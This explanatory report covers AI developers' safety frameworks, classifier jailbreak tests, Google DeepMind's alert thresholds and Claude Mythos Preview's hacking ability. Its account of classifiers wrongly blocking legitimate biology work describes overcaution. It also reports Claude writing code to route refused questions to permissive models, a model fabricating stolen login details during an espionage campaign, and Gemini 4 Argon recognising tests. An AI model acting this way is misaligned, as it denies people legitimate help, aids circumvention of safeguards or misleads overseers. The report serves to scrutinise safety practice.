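### How well the classifiers held before release

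Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the results of a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

However, the challenge used earlier classifiers. Anthropic deployed smaller ones that it had tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be easier to beat. It tested a version close to the final one on about 10,000 prompts that combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks, and the classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent. On a harder set, taken from jailbreaks that had worked well in an earlier bounty, they blocked 98.3 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent for the older system.

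The hours it took people to find a universal jailbreak in the challenge are more informative than the share of prompts blocked, because a person who finds one can use it again for the next question. If attempts were instead independent, each with a 1.7 per cent chance of success on the harder set, somebody who asked 50 questions would have about a 58 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.983^50), and almost no chance of getting all 50.

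A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though technical problems meant they were given an extra day. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better. This is encouraging, but the trial tested only one jailbreak and had only eight people per group.

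When someone reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write variations of it and train the classifiers on those. In one test, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days.

Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to three to six days a month. Those days matter little if an attacker needs the model's constant help for months, but much more if the attacker can get a good plan in a few days and then follow it without the model. Anthropic thinks the first case is more likely, but acknowledged that it was not confident.

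### The cost to legitimate users

Retraining the classifiers against new jailbreaks made them block more harmless questions. They wrongly blocked 21.5 per cent of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9 per cent. Ordinary users would see far fewer wrongful blocks, because few of them ask about advanced biology. Anthropic described the extra computing required as "moderate" and gave no figure.

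Safeguards hindered biologists much more in 2026, when Anthropic launched a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, and blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. The system passed those questions to a weaker model, Opus 5. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate people, but that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

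In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts. In its tests, the new version sent about 85 per cent fewer biology questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5. Most of the questions blocked earlier were ones that Anthropic was willing to allow once it could tell them apart from the rest. Patients can now ask Fable 5 about their test results, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A separate programme gives vetted life scientists looser safeguards on several other Claude models.

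These blocks therefore do the most harm to the people who might develop vaccines and treatments. That harm is easy to overlook when the alternative is a possible catastrophe, and none of the robustness figures measure it.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In the most serious known failure of the safeguards, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, so the contractors needed no jailbreak to get past them. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026. Constantin reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

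A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no one reviewed the traffic. Outside firms vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of those firms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers its policy considers. It concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these firms.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would exploit an exemption for trusted users, because it vetted and monitored those users. The contractors in effect had an exemption without the vetting or monitoring. Anthropic also wrote in the report that a period with the classifiers down is worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, and that it expected the classifiers to be down only rarely. It had also promised to keep testing whether the safeguards worked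 the same way across its products.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. That left 62 out of 133 million exchanges, and no attack is known to have come from the gap. But a reviewing model can miss disguised requests, which many jailbreaks use.

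Anthropic still rated the risk from non-novel weapons as "low" after the gap came to light, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz finds some of the disclosures alarming but is glad Anthropic made them. He says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad.

The automated search for jailbreaks that matched Anthropic's bug bounties in October 2026 should help the company find weak classifiers faster. It would not have found the contractor gap, because the search, like the bounties, only attacks classifiers that are running. Finding a classifier that is switched off requires checking every route by which people reach the model.

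### Scientists who got around the controls

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its models for work that could help develop biological weapons. Some headlines overstated the evidence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the researchers' names partly because it was unsure of their aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says they were working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

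In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work can help vaccine developers, but this project was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform disguised its location and used a service that did not retain the content of conversations.

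Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then set it up to use other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this, after the developer described the task as fixing excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

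In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models. They were less effective against a reseller with about a dozen customers. The reseller got Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on how poxviruses might evade immunity. The remaining cases involved venom compounds and redesigned toxins.

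In these cases, the classifiers blocked some requests and gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, but they did not stop skilled people who were willing to disguise their work and switch models. This is not entirely surprising, because Anthropic had designed the safeguards on its 2025 models mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The switching also shows that one developer's refusals can lose much of their effect when a competitor's model will answer the same question.

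### From Claude Mythos 5 to Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic now calls its threshold for non-novel weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The judgement on CB-1 follows the approach Anthropic took with Opus 4. Without a laboratory trial of a 2026 model, nobody has shown that a novice with Opus 5.5 could make a weapon. But written tests can no longer rule that out, as they might have for earlier models.

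CB-2 is harder to judge. In 2025 it was fairly clear from the evidence that Opus 4 could not help experts much. By August 2026 Anthropic was saying that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant uplift. In September it said it could no longer offer assurance that its current models fell well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user, as it had for older models.

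Even so, in its June system card for Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, while stating that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements can be true under the wording of CB-2, because a model might beat specialists on several tasks while a team using it still needs a specialist.

In 2026, a model can be close to CB-2 and still count as not having reached it, so "not reached" is a weaker claim than it was for the equivalent threshold in 2025. In 2025, Anthropic described Opus 4 as far from that threshold, and its policy required that distance before it could leave stronger safeguards off. Anthropic was more cautious with Fable 5 than the "not reached" verdict required, since it blocked nearly all biology at launch and loosened the restriction later.

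## Google DeepMind's early-warning thresholds

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company reviews it more closely and plans its safeguards. Google DeepMind is trying to judge whether a model is far enough from a dangerous level sooner than Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, which was nearly ready for release when Anthropic had to decide.

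Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's first policy. The first version set dangerous capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, added recommendations on how well developers should protect the weights of models that reach each level (Google DeepMind, 2025). In version 3.0, published in September 2025, the company narrowed its definitions to the most serious threats. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026.

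### Critical levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the dangerous levels Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and defines them as levels at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set one, the company traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need. In the pastry example, a model that can't diagnose a failed folding is of little use to most home cooks, so the CCL would be set at the ability to diagnose one.

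An alert threshold is the point from which a model might reach the CCL before the company's next full assessment. The company uses "early warning evaluations" to check whether a model has reached it. The threshold need not be a test score and can also draw on expert opinion and other information.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches a TCL already poses some danger, whereas an alert threshold indicates only that a model may be near a CCL. There is a TCL for CBRN weapons and another for models that could evade human oversight, but none for computer intrusion.

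The levels most relevant to misuse are short enough to set out in full.

| Level | Who gets the help | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" |
| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Not specified | Enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

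The definitions do not quantify the expected harm, so the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) classifies the CBRN and cyber thresholds as qualitative.

Google DeepMind measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline like the one in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The company uses a more lenient comparison when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a CCL, because it may then consider what other developers' public models can do and how well those developers protect them. A model could therefore reach a CCL because it helps attackers far more than the internet did in the past, and the company could still judge the risk acceptable because a competitor's model helps them as much.

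For both CCLs in the table, the company recommends "Security Level 2+" for the model's weights, which is the second level on RAND's scale plus protection against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. The company reasons that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be able to steal a well-guarded model. It accepts that states might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but thinks stricter security is not worth the lost innovation because defenders can adapt and use AI themselves. This assumes that defenders can adapt fast enough after a theft.

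### A safety margin in numbers

The gap between an alert threshold and a CCL has to allow for two things: how much models will improve before the next assessment, and how much ability the testers have failed to bring out. Written as a formula:

alert threshold = danger level − expected gain before the next assessment − ability the tests may miss

As an example with invented figures, suppose a model that could score 80 out of 100 on a hacking test would be dangerous. The company expects models to gain 12 points before its next assessment, and it thinks skilled attackers could get 8 points more out of a model than its own testers do. It should then set the alert at 60 (80 − 12 − 8).

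A model that scores 58 does not trigger the alert. The table shows how capable its successor would be just before the next assessment when used by a skilled attacker.

| | Score now | Ability the tests missed | Gain before the next assessment | Real ability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 58 | 8 | 12 | 78 |
| Faster progress | 58 | 8 | 20 | 86 |
| Weaker elicitation | 58 | 15 | 12 | 85 |
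| Both slightly worse than planned | 58 | 10 | 13 | 81 |

If everything goes as planned, the model stays just below the danger level of 80. In the other three cases it crosses that level before the next evaluation, and in the last case errors of one and two points are enough to cause this.

More frequent testing helps with fast progress. If the company halved the interval and models gained 6 points in it instead of 12, the 58-point model would reach 72 before the next check. Google DeepMind says it may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. More frequent testing doesn't fix weak elicitation, because testers who miss 15 points in January will probably miss them again in April. The remedy is to give the model better tools and more computing time during the tests, which the company says it tries to do.

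Anthropic set its margin as a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which a developer can measure before running any tests, but later abandoned that buffer. Google DeepMind has not committed to a figure, so it can fit its margin to each danger, but outsiders have no fixed number to hold the company to.

### What an alert sets in motion

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the CCL, consults experts inside or outside the company, and draws up a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards. But if the company finds that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold.

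That option is reasonable when a test is too easy. If every new model scores above 60 and specialists agree that none of them could help with a serious attack, the alert is no longer informative. But a company in a hurry could also use the option to get rid of an inconvenient alert.

If a model has reached a CCL, the company must write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before the model is released outside the company. For misuse, these deployment safeguards are required only for outside release. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop its own staff from misusing a model.

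The company fully assesses each new frontier model before its first outside release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the added abilities could undermine the earlier case that the risk is acceptable. Lighter tests after each round of training help it decide whether to repeat the full assessment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift in 2025 because of its performance in simulated hacking challenges. In its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google judged that the model had not reached the CCL but that a revision might within the next few months, and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards. That August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer before it answers, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift.

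The cyber alert worked as an early warning because it led Google to speed up work on safeguards while it still believed the threshold was some months away. It is harder to say whether that estimate was right. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes Google's published CBRN tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro as only moderately detailed.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. It had trained the model to find, confirm and repair software flaws without human help, and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that the company was wary of the model reaching people who would misuse it. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Hindustan Times' *Google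 Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that the defenders received a version without cyber guardrails so that they could use its full ability.

The findings under the framework appeared in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to 217 pages. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes its summary. Google "cannot rule out" that Argon without safeguards is approaching three levels:

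- the CCL for cyber uplift
- the CCL for CBRN uplift, as far as biological information is concerned
- the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns the ability to undermine or evade human oversight.

Google could not rule out that Argon was getting close to the CCLs, which is roughly what an alert threshold is meant to detect. It did not find that the model had reached either CCL, or even that it might have. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for non-novel weapons in the same month that Google announced Argon. This does not necessarily mean that Argon is less capable, because the two companies define their levels differently and each decides for itself how much doubt is enough to act on.

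Google nonetheless added safeguards, as Anthropic had done when it was similarly unsure about Opus 4. About two weeks after the announcement, Google opened Argon to subscribers and developers. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three defences that work against jailbreaks during a conversation. The first examines the request and the conversation so far. The second uses components inside the model to detect dangerous requests that look harmless. The third monitors the model's reasoning and ends the conversation if it becomes a problem. In Google's own tests, Argon refused to write code that exploits software flaws or to help make biological weapons, and the system blocked more CBRN prompts than earlier models had.

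Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises when it is being tested much more often than its predecessors did, which is a reason for caution about its test results. He finds evidence in both directions on how much this matters. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could hide some of its ability, which would use up a safety margin just as weak elicitation does. Google examined both awareness of testing and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment.

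Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after it made Argon widely available. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google gave Carbon, like Argon, first to selected security experts, and that the Fairwind Program had 650 partners by then. On a test of whether a model can show that a software flaw is exploitable, Carbon scored 54.8 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

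A safety margin depends on how much models improve between assessments, so a two-week gap between releases does not by itself exhaust it. If Google assessed Carbon in full before anybody outside received it, the short interval did no harm. It is harder to decide which test should measure the improvement. On CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws, Carbon scored 71 per cent and Argon 68. Yet Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that in Google's internal tests, Carbon succeeded at writing secure code more than twice as often as Argon. A company that set its margin by CWE-bench alone would think little had changed. Both tests measure defensive work, so neither directly measures how much closer Carbon is to the cyber CCL.

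### Does an alert protect anyone?

An alert commits the company to very little, which is both the main strength and the main weakness of the design. Because the first response is only a review, a false alarm causes little disruption, and the company can set its alert thresholds low. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, by contrast, a model that might have crossed the threshold received burdensome safeguards immediately. A developer under such a rule has more reason to explain away a worrying result.

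However, a review does not stop an attacker. Google DeepMind waits until a model reaches a capability level to choose safeguards, because it says it cannot always know in advance which measures will suit models beyond the current frontier. This is a fair reason to leave the details open, and Anthropic had the same problem when it tried to define its higher safety levels. But good classifiers take months to build, so an alert protects people only if the company has already started building safeguards or starts the day the alert goes off. The framework allows a response plan that does neither.

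Google DeepMind also judges its own margin. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by frontierrisk, finds the new version an improvement, especially for its tracked levels and higher security standard. It criticises the thin section on governance and the reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The criticism of the governance section is easy to confirm, since Google DeepMind mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and an "appropriate governance function" but doesn't name the people or committee who decide. Anthropic at least specifies when its chief executive, board and Trust must agree.

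Google DeepMind responds that the science of assessing these risks is still young, so some subjective judgement is unavoidable. Mowshowitz sees the same move towards overall judgements at all three leading developers. He thinks it works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. The practical decisions so far have seemed reasonable to him. However, he complains that the Argon report often gives scores without explaining what they mean, and compares the model with different predecessors on different tests so that it always comes out ahead.

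Outside testing could reduce the reliance on trust, and Google had independent testers examine Argon for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's review of Gemini 3 objected that Google had not named that model's outside testers. The reader argued that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer.

Late publication makes checking even harder. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety information only weeks later, citing the release's experimental status. Defenders were using Argon without cyber guardrails before the October report appeared. The framework lets the company postpone a full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google may well have finished its assessment before 30 September, but nobody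 outside the company could read the findings then.

The timing was better for the general public, because *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach on 13 October, when the wider release was beginning. Google also expanded its reporting on Argon, and said that the rapid advance of AI called for "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

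## Claude Mythos Preview and the restricted release of hacking ability

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders before anyone else, almost six months before Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for computer intrusion, so the company had no rule for handling a model that could break into widely used software.

Older versions of the policy mentioned cyber operations only as an ability under "active assessment", according to researchers at GovAI. Version 3.0 dropped the mention, and Anthropic gave no reason. The researchers guess that the company had come to think hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Version 3.0 appeared on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview the same day, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

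Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public, largely because of its hacking ability. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

### What the model found

An intruder needs a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and an exploit (a way of using that flaw to do something the software should prevent). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, says Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It says the model found nearly all of them without human steering.

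One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

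The company worried more about exploits than about the flaws themselves. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could carry an attack from the first flaw to the finished result, and that this was a main reason for the restricted release.

Some security specialists suspected that Mythos Preview's hacking ability had been exaggerated. Two months later, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them on exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

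The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use to people who would look for them, and an older model with the same budget might also have found many. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, and their leader saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model probably improves on earlier ones mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves people time.

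### Who got the model first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for defence. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security work.

Anthropic expected other AI developers to match Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability soon, and thought some might not be careful. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses, and planned to try new ones on a weaker model first. A limited release would let defenders repair the most important software before similar models became common. The company's security researchers expect language models to favour defenders in the long run, because programmers can use them to fix flaws before new code ships. Anthropic concedes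 that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI developers release such models carelessly.

The choice of partners follows from this reasoning. A repair to Linux protects everyone who installs the repair, so 50 well-chosen organisations can protect many more people than 50 chosen at random. A hospital or a small firm benefits only when somebody there installs the update.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

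The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a single hacking skill. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

A real intrusion requires many such skills in sequence, so AISI also built practice networks that it calls ranges. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model must complete 32 steps to go from exploring a simulated company network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A second range, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial equipment.

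In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Average steps (of 32) | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
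| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it had improved.

Small gains in per-step reliability can greatly increase the chance of completing a long sequence. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that finishes 30 per cent of the time would succeed at 96.3 per cent of individual steps (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30), and one that finishes 60 per cent of the time would succeed at 98.4 per cent. Under these simplified assumptions, a model can double its completion rate by improving about two percentage points per step, a gain that a test of separate skills could easily miss.

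AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and lacks some common protective software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In April the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems of "Cooling Tower", so its failure there is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment.

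The results could also understate the danger. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a well-funded attacker could let it use more tokens.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI tracks progress by estimating the length of task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The revision raised the estimated growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year.

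Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months, until August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing every task in the set that takes an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The set has only six such tasks, and AISI says it can't yet tell whether the two models represent a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

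AISI had human experts complete just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a length. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The studies use similar methods, so they may share the same errors, but both find that the pace is increasing.

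### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, five months before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used an earlier Claude model to run much of a spying operation. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the operation as the first documented large-scale espionage campaign orchestrated by an AI system, and reports that the attackers automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

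Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it said targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The model also made things up, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work, so somebody had to check its results.

Many outside security researchers were sceptical. They complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others confirm the story or look for the same intruders, and some doubted that attackers could get so much more from the model than legitimate users did. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent remains Anthropic's own estimate, because only Anthropic could see its users' conversations. The figure also doesn't measure how much the remaining human work mattered, such as choosing a target, which may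 take ten minutes but determine the rest of the attack.

Even so, a rough calculation shows why the figure attracted attention. If a team used to do all the work itself and now does 20 per cent of it, it can run five times as many intrusions, or ten times as many if it does 10 per cent. This assumes that the attackers' own time limited them, which is plausible for a skilled team but less so for a group that lacks targets or money.

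Unlike AISI's ranges, the real organisations targeted in the campaign had defenders. Most of the 30 apparently kept the intruders out, though the attackers were using a much weaker model than Mythos Preview. The group also had state backing, so the case shows AI saving experts time but gives little evidence about whether a novice could do the same.

### From fifty partners to the public

Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. It also said that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no one else had either.

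A week later, Anthropic released such a model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that detect requests about hacking and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic now called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Glasswing partners got the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

The classifiers are unlikely to have changed much between 2 and 9 June. On 2 June, Anthropic said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it released on 9 June were strong but imprecise, and Anthropic accepted, as with biology, that the classifiers would block harmless requests.

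In early tests, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win a bounty for a universal jailbreak and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another tester made harmful requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

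Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard. It nonetheless trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

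Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a developer must act, and no agreed standard existed. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions: how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

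In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, then its strongest models for cyber work. In October, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals whose work the classifiers would otherwise block.

### Whether defenders can patch first

Attackers can repeat an AI-run intrusion cheaply. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing partners, the 100 million tokens of one AISI attempt would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how much the model reads and writes. With three successes in ten attempts, a completed attack on the practice network would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. Mythos 5 costs less than half as much per token. A criminal group could afford many attempts, though it would need more of them to break into a defended network.

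Repairing a flaw takes longer than finding one, because people have to confirm the flaw, then write, distribute and install the repair. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was saying that these steps, rather than finding flaws, had become the bottleneck.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model finds 1,000 flaws at once, maintainers can repair 100 a month, and attackers get an equally good model after six months. At that point, maintainers have repaired most of the flaws, but 400 are still unrepaired, and an attacker may need only one. A longer head start or faster repairs would help. Attackers may not have to wait long, since AISI finds that open-weight models now trail closed ones in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured for models from 2025.

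Anthropic is trying to speed up the repair of software flaws by changing its disclosure deadlines. By convention, someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes it after a fixed period, which gives the developer time to repair it and a reason not to delay. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* describes the changes, which Anthropic announced in November 2026 and which apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

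| Period | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Report to publication, serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Report to publication, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| No reply from the maintainer, before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Repair available to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

The old deadlines assumed that people write repairs at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic says neither is true any more. The second assumption matters more. To use invented figures, if there is a 1 per cent chance each month that somebody else finds a flaw, the chance over three months is about 3 per cent, and keeping the flaw secret for that long adds little risk. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the chance over three months is about 49 per cent.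 Anthropic reports only that it sees more rediscovery as models improve.

Publication also tells attackers about unrepaired flaws, so a shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. Anthropic still has reports of serious flaws that it has not made public after the 90-day deadline, and it is giving the maintainers responsible for them 30 more days. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and Anthropic acknowledges that the shorter deadline puts more pressure on them. It promises to suggest a repair where it can and to agree on a manageable rate before reporting many flaws to one project. It will also negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in the standards the internet runs on.

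### Whether frameworks need a cyber threshold

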